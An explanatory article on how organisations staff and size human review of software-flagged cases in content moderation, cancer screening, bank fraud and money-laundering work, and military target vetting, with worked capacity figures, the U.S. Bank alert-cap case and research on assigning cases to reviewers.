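# Human review of machine-flagged cases at high volume: content moderation, medical screening, fraud detection and the comparison with military target vetting

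## How a review queue works in four settings

A review queue is a list of cases that software has picked out of a much larger stream for a person to decide. Social media companies run such queues for posts that may break their rules, cancer screening programmes for scans and cell samples, and banks for payments that may involve fraud or money laundering. Armed forces increasingly run them for buildings, vehicles and people that may be military targets. In most of these settings no staff could read the whole stream, and few organisations trust the software to act alone on everything it finds, so a comparatively small number of people decide on the flagged cases.

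Most published evidence on how well people review flagged cases comes from the civilian settings. Much less is public about military targeting, where software now nominates candidate targets faster than staff can check them. The experience of moderators, screeners and fraud analysts applies to targeting only to the extent that the work is similar.

### The common sequence

Each setting has a stream of incoming cases, such as posts, mammograms, card payments or drone video. A model scores each case by how closely it resembles what the organisation is looking for, and flags those that score above a threshold staff chose beforehand. In some systems a flag triggers an action immediately. In others it puts the case in a review queue, and the action starts if a person accepts the flag. If evidence later shows that the decision was wrong, the organisation may be able to correct it.

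According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), the company, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses one model to predict whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate enforcement system to determine whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to reviewers. Meta can therefore use the same model with a cautious or an aggressive enforcement policy. It also trains the model on reviewers' decisions, so both correct and mistaken decisions affect how the model scores similar posts later.

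### Platform moderation

Users report posts to a platform, and the platform's own models find others. On Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022), software sends each post to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge. It puts posts with a risk of offline harm, such as those about terrorism or suicide, first in the queue, along with violating posts that are likely to reach a large audience. Meta says that reviewers previously often spent too much time on minor violations or on posts that plainly broke no rule. The reviewer decides whether the post violates a policy and, if so, marks which one. If the company removes a post by mistake, it can restore it.

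Most content removals never pass through a review queue. TikTok reported removing about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them through automated systems with no human review (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, examined 439 million moderation decisions that eight large platforms reported to an EU database over four months, and found that the platforms had enforced the vast majority automatically. The database exists because the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give each affected user a statement of reasons, with information on how to contest the decision.

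### Breast and cervical screening

Medical screening programmes invite people who have no symptoms. In breast screening, each case is a set of X-ray images, which a radiologist or another trained reader checks for signs of cancer. There are few enough cases for people to read them all, though this takes a lot of specialists' time, and many European programmes have two readers look at every set. Programmes that add software to score the images or mark suspicious areas must decide whether it should advise the readers, sort their work or replace one of them.

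If the readers think something looks wrong, the programme calls the woman back for more imaging and sometimes a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a little tissue for testing. Approving a flag therefore leads to a better test, and treatment follows only if that test confirms the suspicion. A wrong flag causes the woman worry, takes up her time and may put her through an unnecessary biopsy. A missed cancer can do far more harm, and it may go undetected until a doctor diagnoses it between screening rounds, as an interval cancer.

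Cervical screening samples go to a laboratory, where many programmes first test them for human papillomavirus, the cause of nearly all cervical cancers. A specialist then examines the cells from positive samples for abnormal changes. Some laboratories use software that selects the most suspicious cells on a digital slide for the specialist to examine. An abnormal result leads to colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix.

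### Bank fraud and money laundering

Banks run two different queues. For card fraud, a model scores each payment while the shop's terminal waits, and the bank approves, declines or holds it. An analyst may then review the account and ask the customer whether they made the payment. A wrong flag embarrasses the customer at the till, but one phone call usually resolves it.

Software for detecting money laundering mostly examines transactions after they happen and looks for longer patterns, such as a run of cash deposits that each stay just under a reporting limit. An analyst compares the alert with the customer's history and either closes it or passes it to an investigator. If the suspicion holds, the bank files a report with the national authority that collects them, and it may close the account. The law generally forbids the bank to tell the customer about the report. A customer who is wrongly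 reported therefore cannot complain, and the bank loses one of the usual ways of learning about its mistakes.

### Military targets: vetting and validation

In military targeting, the incoming data are satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and documents. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the main American system. Computer-vision models find potential targets in live video and put a yellow box around each, and analysts validate the labels. A user can then select a target, compare the aircraft or weapons within reach and order the strike, all in the same interface.

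US procedure divides the human check into two steps, vetting and validation, that people often conflate. A detailed public account is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), a 230-page manual. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) reported its disclosure that November. Target vetting is an intelligence task in which specialists assess whether the information behind a candidate target is accurate, and so how confident the command can be that the target is what the file describes. Target validation is an operational and legal task that establishes that a strike would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a force may shoot.

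Suppose a file lists a warehouse as an ammunition store. Vetting checks whether the building is an ammunition store, at those coordinates, and in use by the enemy. Validation checks whether attacking such a store would be lawful and worthwhile. A correctly identified hospital would pass vetting but fail validation, unless the enemy was using it for military purposes. A vetting error is harder to notice, because validation depends on vetting for its facts. If the warehouse is really a bakery, the lawyer who reviews the file still reads about an ammunition store and may well approve the attack.

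Under the manual, the command sends its candidates for vetting to four intelligence agencies (the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency), and each votes to concur, concur with comments, not concur or abstain. They judge nine elements, including location, function and sourcing, and leave concerns about the strike itself for validation. If an agency does not respond, the command may not record an abstention and must tell the commander that the vote is missing. The agencies have 10 working days for a routine request and 48 hours for an expedited one. Because the agencies have limited capacity, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised commands to submit about 20 candidates a session and to justify any larger number.

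The 2016 manual let commanders skip vetting, though the Joint Chiefs advised against it. By 2018, the US joint targeting doctrine, *JP 3-60*, treated vetting as an optional process for candidates that the commander considers at high risk of being misidentified or of having a civilian as well as a military use. *JP 3-60* explains that vetting everything would strain the intelligence agencies and take attention from the risky cases. The agencies' answers do not limit the commander's authority to strike. Every candidate still had to be validated. NATO's doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, also includes validation, which it assigns to a Target Validation Board.

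Approval in this setting may be an entry on a planning list or the last human act before a launch. In deliberate planning, validation only puts a target on a list. Staffs then match weapons to it and estimate the harm to civilians, the commander approves a ranked list, and units receive orders and check before attacking that the target's location and identity still match the file. For fleeting targets, the same steps overlap in a much shorter cycle. Software can shorten it further. According to Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, a 2026 report for the defence publisher Janes that drew on talks with the manufacturer, parts of the system can run to the point where an operator approves a target and the software connects sensor to weapon. Under NATO doctrine, an assessment follows the strike to inform later operations. It includes tracking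 civilian casualties, though it cannot undo deaths from a mistaken strike.

### The measures, on one day's flags

In a hypothetical example, a system receives 1,000,000 cases a day, and 1% of them (10,000) are the kind it is meant to detect. The machine catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990,000.

| | Real | Not real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 19,800 | 28,800 |
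| Not flagged | 1,000 | 970,200 | 971,200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are real, here 1%. Recall is the share of real cases that the machine flags, here 90%. Doctors call this sensitivity, and in breast screening "recall" usually means calling a woman back. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 9,000 out of 28,800, or 31%. More than two in three flags are wrong, even though the machine wrongly flags only 2% of harmless cases, because there are 99 harmless cases for every real one.

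With b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the share of harmless cases that the machine wrongly flags, precision is

b × r ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

If the base rate falls to 0.1% and the machine's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, precision drops to about 4%. On a test set in which half the cases are real, the same machine has a precision of 98%. A developer may quote that figure honestly, but most of the cases in the reviewers' queue will still be false alarms. Overall accuracy can also mislead. At the original 1% base rate, the machine is right about 97.9% of all cases, while a machine that never flagged anything would be right about 99%.

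The threshold sets where on this scale the system works. Raising it produces fewer flags, usually with a larger share of them correct, but misses more real cases. Lowering it does the opposite. Meta describes the same trade-off in content moderation, where technology that is too aggressive removes millions of posts that break no rule, and technology that is not aggressive enough treats an altered screenshot of known misinformation as new.

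Reviewers can reject false flags, but they cannot catch the 1,000 missed cases, which never enter the queue. A perfect reviewer who read all 28,800 flags would reject 19,800 of them, and every action that followed would be correct. Reviewers who accepted every flag would let through 19,800 wrong actions in a day.

All these figures depend on a ground truth, the best available answer to what each case really was, and the quality of that answer varies greatly between settings. A biopsy gives a fairly firm answer, but only for the women the programme calls back. A cardholder can usually tell the bank whether a payment was theirs, but banks seldom learn what became of a money-laundering report. On platforms, the answer is an interpretation of a policy, and two careful reviewers may disagree. Social Media Today reports that TikTok claims 97.6% precision for its automated decisions in the second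 half of 2025, but that figure depends on what the company counts as a correct decision. If "correct" meant only that no user had successfully appealed, the figure would be higher than if fresh reviewers had judged a sample. After a military strike, much of the evidence lies in rubble, often on ground the attacker does not control.

### Three meanings of "human review"

Organisations use the phrase for three arrangements. In case-by-case review, a person accepts or rejects every flag before the organisation acts, which in the example means 28,800 decisions a day. In review of disputed cases, the machine acts alone on most flags, and people see only those where the score is uncertain, two judgments conflict or the affected person objects. In supervision through samples, nobody looks at individual cases before the system acts, but people write the rules, test the models, check a sample of past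 decisions and adjust the system when the error rate rises.

Case-by-case review can catch any wrong flag, provided the reviewer has the time and independence to disagree with the machine. When people review only disputed cases, they miss the machine's high-confidence errors unless someone complains. Supervision can show how often the system errs, but it doesn't stop individual errors before they do harm.

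The large platforms mostly combine the last two. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a gradual move to "AI-first enforcement", in which staff set the policies, test and monitor the models, and keep the high-impact decisions, including final appeals when an account is disabled. Companies' descriptions of their own practice may be unreliable, though. Papaevangelou and Votta point out that X reported to the EU database that people had made all its moderation decisions, and had done so on the day of detection, while its transparency reports mentioned automated tools.

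US targeting doctrine combines two kinds of review. In validation, a designated authority decides on every candidate target. Vetting, since the 2018 doctrine, covers only the cases that a commander considers doubtful. An official can therefore truthfully say that a human reviewed a target when a lawyer and an operations officer worked from the file but no intelligence specialist outside the command checked whether the file was right.

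## Choosing how much to flag and how many people to review it

The flagging threshold determines how many cases need review, and the number of reviewers limits how many can be read carefully. Organisations that set the two separately often discover a mismatch only when the queue starts to grow.

### The capacity formula

If N is the number of flagged cases a day, t the minutes a reviewer needs for each, and H the hours each reviewer works, the number of reviewers needed is

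R = N × t ÷ (60 × H).

In the example, the machine flags 28,800 cases a day. At 2 minutes a case, reviewing them takes 960 hours, so the organisation needs 138 reviewers on shift each day, each working 7 hours. If cases arrive seven days a week and each reviewer works five, it must employ about 193 people, plus cover for holidays, sickness and training.

A team of 20 has 140 hours a day. It can decide 4,200 cases properly and leave 24,600 unread, or it can spend 17.5 seconds on every case. With the second option, a person sees every flag but perhaps does little more than glance at it.

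The time per case varies more than the formula suggests. In *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (2026), Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues describe a hypothetical regional bank that receives 800 alerts a day, each taking 15 minutes to review. About 90% are false. By the formula, the bank needs 29 analysts, who spend 180 of their 200 combined hours a day on customers who did nothing wrong. Jagtiani and colleagues suppose that an AI assistant could halve the alerts needing manual review and cut the time for each to 9 minutes, which would reduce the need to 9 analysts. Much of that saving depends on the assistant closing 400 alerts a day without missing any real fraud. Their main support for the halving is a software vendor's article about filtering security logs, which is weak evidence for fraud teams.

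When arrivals exceed capacity, the backlog grows by the difference every day. For the team of 20, it grows by 24,600 cases a day and reaches 172,200 after a week, which is 41 days of work. If the team reads in order of arrival, a case that arrives at the end of that week waits about six weeks. A long queue doesn't slow new arrivals or speed up the reviewers, so the backlog keeps growing until someone reduces the intake or adds capacity, or until staff leave some cases unread.

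Even a team that matches the average arrival rate will fall behind at times, because reviewers can't use idle time from a quiet period to clear cases that arrive later. In the standard model of a single reviewer with random arrivals and handling times, the average time from arrival to decision is t ÷ (1 − u), where t is the average handling time and u is the fraction of time the reviewer is busy. If cases take 2 minutes to handle on average, the average time to a decision is 10 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, 40 minutes at 95% and more than three hours at 99%. A large team that shares one queue has much shorter waits, but they also climb steeply as use approaches 100%. The 138 reviewers in the example would be busy 99.4% of the time, and lowering that to 85% would take 162 reviewers.

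Surges can also exceed that margin. During the GameStop share frenzy of January 2021, phishing messages with a stock-market theme rose 150–200% above their usual level, according to Jagtiani and colleagues.

### What to do with the excess

An organisation that cannot read all its flags can raise the threshold, rank the cases and read only the top of the list, let software decide some of them, hire, delay the action, or reduce the intake. With 20 reviewers, and assuming that they make no mistakes on the cases they read, some of these choices have the following results for one day:

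| Choice | Real cases missed | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|
| Hire up to 138 reviewers and read everything | 1,000 | 0 |
| Raise the threshold until 20 reviewers can cope | 7,000 | 0 |
| Read 4,200 flags at random, close the rest | about 8,700 | 0 |
| Read 4,200 flags at random, act on the rest | 1,000 | about 16,900 |

The second row shows a hypothetical stricter threshold at which the machine catches 30% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.12% of harmless ones. It would produce about 4,190 flags a day, 72% of them correct. Reviewers would have a shorter queue with a larger share of real cases, but they could not tell from the queue that the machine now missed 7,000 real cases a day instead of 1,000.

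Ranking the flags by score and reading the top 4,200 selects the same cases as a fixed cut-off on an average day. On a busy day the cut-off rises, so analysts skip some payments they would have checked on a quiet day. The organisation keeps a list of the skipped cases, which it can sample or come back to. It can rank by likely harm as well as by score, as Meta does.

Automatic decisions do the least damage on flags with the lowest and highest scores. An organisation can automatically close flags that score just above the threshold, act on those scored as near certain, and have people review the rest. Automatic closing will miss some real cases, and automatic action will sometimes be wrong, with no reviewer able to step in. Whether to close or act automatically should therefore depend on which mistake is worse.

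Hiring more reviewers leaves the threshold unchanged, but it costs money and takes time. It may be slow where the work needs specialists, as in reading mammograms, and experienced reviewers must pause their own work to train new ones.

Jagtiani and colleagues argue that banks should hold risky payments long enough for a person to check them, because some scams that use a faked executive's voice or face now end in a transfer within 10 to 30 minutes of first contact. They cite British figures for fraud in which the victim is tricked into sending the money. In 2024, after banks had invested in detection and in interrupting payments, the number of cases fell by 20%, though losses fell by only 2%. These figures fit the argument, but it is unclear from them how much was due to delay and how much to better detection. Holding payments helps a team handle a temporary surge in flags, but it adds no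 reviewing hours, so held payments pile up if flags exceed capacity every day. If 90% of alerts are false, nine honest customers also wait for every fraud that the hold interrupts.

An organization can reduce the number of cases that enter the system. A bank can withdraw a risky service, and a platform can narrow its rules. The Joint Chiefs of Staff did something similar when they advised commands to submit about 20 candidate targets a session for vetting. The drawback is that people lose a service or operations have to wait.

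### Platforms replace reviewers with models

Large platforms have mostly chosen automation. TikTok already removes most violating uploads without human review. In March 2026 Meta said, in a statement quoted by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside companies for enforcement. It said the systems suited repetitive reviews of graphic content, and areas such as drug sales and scams where offenders keep changing tactics. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) named Accenture among the firms that had supplied moderators, and reported that Meta had recently begun testing tools built on large language models. The market-research firm eMarketer's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale* linked the decision to Meta's January 2025 plan to cut back on outside fact-checkers.

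Reports in June 2026 suggested a faster change. According to eMarketer's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation processes with AI*, the Financial Times had reported that Meta would replace more than 90% of its review staff for certain types of content by the end of the year. According to the OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, AI had already replaced about 50% of human moderation on Facebook and Instagram. The OECD labels that summary as AI-generated, so the figure may be unreliable.

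Automating a share of cases can also reduce the staff needed by a much smaller share, because the cases left to people are often the slow ones. In the running example, suppose a model took over 90% of the 28,800 flags and the remaining 2,880 needed 10 minutes each instead of 2. The organisation would still need 69 reviewers, half the original number. If it cut staff by 90% as well, the remaining 14 would have about 2 minutes for each of the hardest cases.

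Social Media Today quoted Meta as saying that it would deploy the systems across its apps once they "consistently perform better than our current methods". That standard is low if the current reviewers have only seconds for each case, and a model that meets it may still do worse than reviewers with enough time.

Some doubt that models suit areas where offenders keep changing tactics. Jagtiani and colleagues warn that models trained on past patterns tend to fail together when conditions change. Their example is the property company Zillow, which in 2021 used several models trained on the same period of rising house prices. When the market slowed, all of them overestimated prices, and the company reported losses of $881 million for the year. They propose running models that differ from one another and sending a case to a person when the models disagree. This would keep people reviewing cases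 where tactics are changing, but it would miss a new scam that every model classified as harmless.

### U.S. Bank caps its alerts

For years U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, based the number of cases it flagged on how many staff it had to review them. Its parent company, U.S. Bancorp, accepted the US Justice Department's statement of these facts as accurate in 2018, as part of an agreement to defer prosecution.

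From 2004 the bank monitored transactions with SearchSpace software. One of its tools scored every transaction each month by how unusual it was for the customer. On the vendor's recommendation, the bank set this tool to produce a fixed number of alerts a month instead of an alert for every transaction above a given score. The bank cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although it was growing. A second set of tools applied 22 rules for spotting suspicious activity, and the bank capped the number of alerts from the six rules that produced the most. For wire transfers, staff picked out a few alerts to investigate. In June 2013 the software flagged more than 57,000 customers, some perhaps counted twice, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

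*Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from FinCEN, the US Treasury agency that collects reports of suspicious transactions, describes another filter. If one of the rules had flagged an account in the previous 90 days, the system generated no new alert on it, however suspicious the later activity looked. A limited review of three rules in 2013 concluded that this had suppressed about 6,888 productive alerts.

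For much of this period the bank had 25 to 30 investigators. As early as 2005, its own documents described the limits as a risk and as increasingly based on staffing levels. In December 2009 the officer in charge of anti-money-laundering work wrote to the chief compliance officer that the bank would file 47% more suspicious activity reports that year than in 2007, with only 15.6% more staff. He called the team "stretched dangerously thin" and asked for a meeting. He got no answer and wrote again in April 2010. Several months later the bank hired two more investigators.

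The bank had a rough idea of what it was missing because of the caps. Its staff regularly took a small sample of alerts from just below the cut-off and investigated them as if the system had flagged them. By October 2009 they had tested 47 such alerts and filed reports on 17, or 36% (misstated as 26% in the officer's memo). In November 2011 the employee who ran the tests reported that, over the past year, between 30% and 80% of the sampled alerts had led to a report, depending on the rule. Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank had nobody to investigate the extra alerts.

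In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the customers concerned would eventually cross the threshold and be reviewed then, but in the small sample behind this claim, fewer than half had crossed it. According to the Justice Department, the main reason was that the tests kept finding suspicious activity that the bank lacked the resources to pursue. The employee left that out of the minutes partly because he knew that the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, could ask to see them and would disapprove.

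A new anti-money-laundering officer, who arrived in July 2012, ordered an end to the quota. In February 2013 the bank replaced it with fixed score thresholds, chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month, the same as the old limit. The caps on the rules stayed until 2014. The staff could not keep up even with the reduced number of alerts, and in January 2013 an employee reported that the backlog had grown significantly since November.

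Under a 2015 order from the regulator, the bank reanalysed six months of transactions without these limits and included money transfers for non-customers, which it had left unmonitored. The exercise produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 suspicious activity reports, on transactions worth $719 million. The extra alerts came to about 4,000 a month, or 134 for each of 30 investigators. There was only one report for every 11 alerts, a much lower rate than in the earlier tests. Those tests had looked only at the band next to the cut-off, where suspicious cases are likely to be most concentrated, so they showed that the threshold was too high but not how far to lower it.

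The caps cost far more than they saved in salaries. The Justice Department's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (2018) reports a penalty of $528 million, and FinCEN's settlement added $70 million. By then the bank had spent more than $200 million improving its programme and employed 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts.

In March 2020 FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. Two subordinates had told him they considered the capped system inadequate, and the agency found that he had not done enough about it. Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer* explains that the agency had never before penalised such an officer for not preventing failures of this kind. The trade association ACFCS reported an objection that the fine might be illegal, because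 technically only the anti-money-laundering officer and the board are accountable for gaps in the programme.

### Tuning by risk and tuning by headcount

Regulators expect banks to choose thresholds, but they object to the way U.S. Bank did it, which was to start with its existing team and move the threshold until the work fit. In the Justice Department's account of the rules, a bank should test its thresholds, record why they suit its risks, and assign enough staff for the risk and volume that result. A bank that tunes by risk therefore starts by examining what its unread cases contain, then works out how many staff it needs.

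The first approach can be written as a rule. Lower the threshold as long as

p × V > c,

where p is the share of real cases in the next band below it, V is the harm that catching one prevents, and c is the cost of reviewing one alert. Suppose an alert takes 15 minutes of an analyst who costs $40 an hour, so that c is $10. If one alert in 100 is real, reviewing the band is worthwhile when catching a case is worth more than $1,000. If half are real, as in some of U.S. Bank's samples, $20 is enough. V is the hard number to estimate. In card fraud the bank often loses the money itself, so it has a reason to get V right. In money laundering most of the harm falls on other people, and a bank that counted only its own costs would flag too little.

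Banks nonetheless have a serious case for tuning. Every threshold leaves something out, and time spent on weak alerts leaves investigators less time for strong ones. U.S. Bank's memoranda justified the smaller monthly quota on the ground that its rules were more likely to find suspicious activity, so investigators should concentrate on them. Jagtiani and colleagues add that long queues of mostly false alerts wear investigators out. A bank that investigated everything would also investigate many innocent customers. This reasoning would have supported U.S. Bank's choices if the alerts it dropped had been weak, but the bank's own tests showed that many were strong, and it had capped the productive rules as well.

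An outsider cannot tell from the setting alone whether an organisation is tuning by risk or to a quota. The score thresholds of February 2013 looked like a measure of risk, but staff had worked backwards to them from a quota. The organisation's response when a sample finds real cases below the line is better evidence. An organisation tuning by risk lowers the threshold or records why the extra cases are not worth the cost, whereas U.S. Bank ended the sampling.

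The US military's reasons for making target vetting optional combine the two kinds of tuning, because they depend on both the agencies' capacity and the risk of each candidate target. Nobody can say how well the choice to skip vetting matches the risk without checking a sample of the targets that skipped it.

### Assigning cases to particular reviewers

A single threshold treats reviewers as interchangeable, although one analyst may be good at spotting false identities and another at spotting unusual payments. Machine-learning methods known as learning to defer decide for each case whether a model or a person should handle it. The older, simpler approach sends a person every case where the model's prediction is uncertain, while learning to defer also estimates whether the person would do better.

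Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, extended this to a team whose members can each handle only so many cases. Their system, DeCCaF, has three parts. A classifier estimates how likely a case is to be fraud. A second model estimates, for each analyst, the chance that this person would decide the case correctly. It learns from past decisions and needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, which is usually all a bank has. An assignment program then distributes a whole batch, such as a day's alerts, so as to maximise

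Σᵢ Σₐ P(correct | case i, decision-maker a) × A(i, a).

Each case must go to exactly one decision-maker, either an analyst or the model, and each analyst receives the number of cases set for that day. In training, errors count in proportion to their cost, since approving a fraudster usually costs far more than turning away an honest applicant.

When the best reviewers are scarce, assigning a whole batch of cases together can produce more correct decisions than assigning them one by one. Suppose Anna has a 95% chance of being right on case 1 and a 90% chance on case 2, Ben has a 90% chance on case 1 and a 60% chance on case 2, and each has time for one case. If the system takes the cases in order and gives each to the best person available, Anna gets case 1 and Ben gets case 2, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. Giving Ben case 1 and Anna case 2 raises it to 1.80.

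Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public dataset of one million artificial bank account applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. A separate model raised the alerts, and DeCCaF distributed them among its classifier and nine analysts, with roughly a tenth going to each. The researchers ran 25 variations of each of six scenarios, which combined two alert rates with three ratios between the costs of the two kinds of error. They compared DeCCaF with assigning cases at random, letting the classifier decide every case, rejecting every flagged application, and an earlier method that fills the best-scoring analyst's capacity first.

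DeCCaF cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average and did significantly better than every alternative in five of the six scenarios. In the scenario with the lower alert rate and the middle cost ratio, errors cost 3.4 units per 100 cases, against 3.63 for the earlier method, 4.0 for random assignment and 4.58 for the classifier alone. In the sixth scenario, which had the lower alert rate and the lowest cost for wrongly rejecting an applicant, DeCCaF beat random assignment in only 56% of the variations, too few to show a difference. At that cost ratio, its estimates of which decisions analysts would get right were worse than chance.

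The nine analysts were synthetic, because the researchers found no large public dataset in which many people had judged the same cases. A formula generated the analysts' decisions by flipping the correct answer with a probability that depended on the case and the alert model's score. The researchers also set each analyst's error rate low enough that the analyst would, on average, do better than rejecting all flagged applications. The experiment shows that the program can exploit differences between reviewers where they exist, but it cannot show that real fraud analysts differ in these ways or that adding them improves on the model.

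The synthetic analysts also do not tire, so their errors stay the same whether they have decided five cases or five hundred, and the program takes the daily limit as given. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) accounts for fatigue with a system that counts the cases a person has already handled and uses that count when deciding whether to send another. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) addresses delay by making the penalty for passing a case to an expert depend on how busy the experts already are. Its system learns as it goes from the experts' answers, which arrive late and only for the cases it sent them.

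Alves and colleagues also note that if a system sends the hardest cases to the best analyst, that analyst's error rate will rise, and a manager who compares error rates may conclude that the best analyst is one of the worst. They suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and supply fresh data for retraining.

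## How fast reviewers can work before quality falls

The capacity formula depends on the minutes spent per case, which the running example assumed to be two. If careful review takes four, the organisation needs twice as many reviewers. If a manager insists on two anyway, the queue may still clear on time while reviewers miss more real cases and uphold more wrong flags.

Four effects can lower the quality of review. They often occur together, but their remedies differ, so a manager needs to know which ones are present.

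| Effect | What happens | Pattern in the records | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time per case | The reviewer decides before looking at everything relevant | Errors rise with cases per hour, at any time of day | A slower pace and more staff |
| Fatigue | The reviewer tires over a long shift | Errors rise with hours worked, even at a steady pace | Shorter shifts |
| Falling vigilance | Attention drifts during unbroken monitoring | Misses rise within a session and drop again after a break | Breaks and changes of task |
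| Rarity | The reviewer seldom sees a real case and stops expecting one | Reviewers miss more of the same cases when real ones are rarer | A queue with a larger share of real cases |

An overall error rate mixes all four. To separate them, an organisation needs to know when each decision was made and when the reviewer last took a break. It also needs to know the correct answer for the cases reviewers dismissed as well as those they accepted. Medical screening has some of the best records of this kind, because many missed cancers are found later.

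### The legal limit for cervical slides

US federal regulations (eCFR) allow one person to examine at most 100 cervical screening slides in 24 hours, across all the laboratories where they work, and require them to spread those slides over at least an eight-hour workday. Someone who screens for four hours may examine 50. Laboratories may not use the limit as a performance target. Each laboratory's technical supervisor must also set a personal limit for every screener, based on that person's accuracy, and reassess it at least every six months. The evidence of accuracy comes partly from rechecking 10% of the slides that the screener passed as negative.

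The limit of 100 cytology slides in eight hours leaves 4.8 minutes for each. It rests on expert consensus, according to *Cytology Workload Issues*, a presentation by Gutierrez (2016) of the Food and Drug Administration. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later collected timings from 102 screeners, and the median time for reading a whole slide by hand was consistent with a limit of about 100. Gutierrez noted that using the slower 75th-percentile time instead could require changing the limit.

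New York's limit is stricter than the federal one. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) caps screeners at 80 gynaecological slides a day, which a laboratory director may raise to 96 for an experienced and accurate screener. Revisions that the department proposed in August 2026 appear to replace both figures with the federal limit of 100, and to require anyone who examines that many to spend eight hours reading slides.

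### Counting computer-assisted slides

Imaging software can reduce how much of a slide the screener looks at. One system, ThinPrep, picks out 22 fields of view on each slide, and another, FocalPoint, picks out 10. If the screener sees nothing abnormal in those fields, the laboratory reports the slide as negative. Otherwise the screener examines the whole slide. The FDA set a limit of 200 slides a day for ThinPrep when it approved the system in 2003, and 170 for FocalPoint in 2008, according to CAP TODAY's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*.

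Laboratories then counted assisted slides in different ways, and in 2010 the FDA gave them a single method. A slide that the screener examines in full counts as 1, a slide where they look only at the selected fields counts as 0.5, and a slide that needs both counts as 1.5. The total may not exceed 100. If m is the share of assisted slides that need both, the daily maximum is

100 ÷ (0.5 + m).

The limit allows 200 slides if none needs a full examination and 143 if one in five does. A slide that gets a full examination counts three times as much toward the limit, so a screener under pressure to read many slides has a reason to dismiss a doubtful field.

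Professional bodies considered this limit too high. In *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*, Elsheikh (2012) reported that an American Society of Cytopathology group he chaired recommended an average of no more than 70 slides a day by the FDA's count, with at most seven hours of screening in an eight-hour shift. When one slide in five needs a full examination, 70 counted slides are 100 real ones. Elsheikh (2015) explained that 70 is a ceiling for a laboratory's average, not for each individual. The group also recommended that screeners fully examine at least 15% of assisted slides, or twice the rate of abnormal findings if that is higher, which removes some of the temptation to skip full examinations. Several other professional societies endorsed the advice, including the American Society for Cytotechnology. ASCT (2012) also pointed out that the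 legal limit dates from before automated screening and much of the data entry that screeners now do.

The task force also distrusted the manufacturers' trials behind the FDA's device limits. In the ThinPrep trial, most of the eight screeners read slides for only about four to six hours a day, and the company scaled their hourly speeds up to eight hours. The highest daily figure, 230 slides, came from a person who averaged 4.2 hours, while the one laboratory whose staff averaged 7.8 hours reached 109. The trials also left out the time screeners spend checking a patient's history and entering results.

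That omitted time makes a large difference at high speed. By Elsheikh's estimate, handling a slide takes 48 seconds and the computer work another 43, however fast the screener goes. In an eight-hour day of n slides, the seconds left for looking at each one are

28,800 ÷ n − 91.

A ThinPrep screener who reviews 100 slides a day has 197 seconds to look at each slide, or 8.9 seconds per field. At 200 slides a day, the screener has 53 seconds per slide, or 2.4 per field. Doubling the pace therefore cuts looking time per slide by 73%. Faster work has a similar effect in any queue where a reviewer must open a file and record a decision, because those steps take about as long at any pace and nearly all the time saved comes out of judging the case.

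### What screeners lose when they speed up

Elsheikh and colleagues tested the effect of speed on three ThinPrep screeners, who worked first at their usual pace, then as fast as they could without harming quality, and finally 15% faster than that. Over eight weeks their average rose from 87 to 118 slides a day. They spent less time on the selected fields and examined fewer slides in full, and the share of slides they reported as abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%. Levi and colleagues repeated the design with three FocalPoint screeners, who went from 77 slides a day to 114. Their time on the selected fields fell from 5.5 to 3.7 minutes a slide, and the share of slides they reported as abnormal fell from 15.5% to 10.5%.

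Six people are a small sample. The pace also rose in every phase, so a change in the patients over those weeks could explain some of the drop. Still, two laboratories with different equipment got much the same result.

Multiplying the rates by the number of slides shows that screeners found few or no more abnormal slides a day when they worked faster. The ThinPrep screeners went from about 9.0 to 9.8 while reading 31 more slides, and the FocalPoint screeners still found about 12 while reading 49% more. In a programme where every woman's slide is read once, the faster pace means more missed abnormalities. A bank with thousands of unread alerts could still benefit from faster reading if it found more fraud in total, but these figures suggest that the gain soon disappears.

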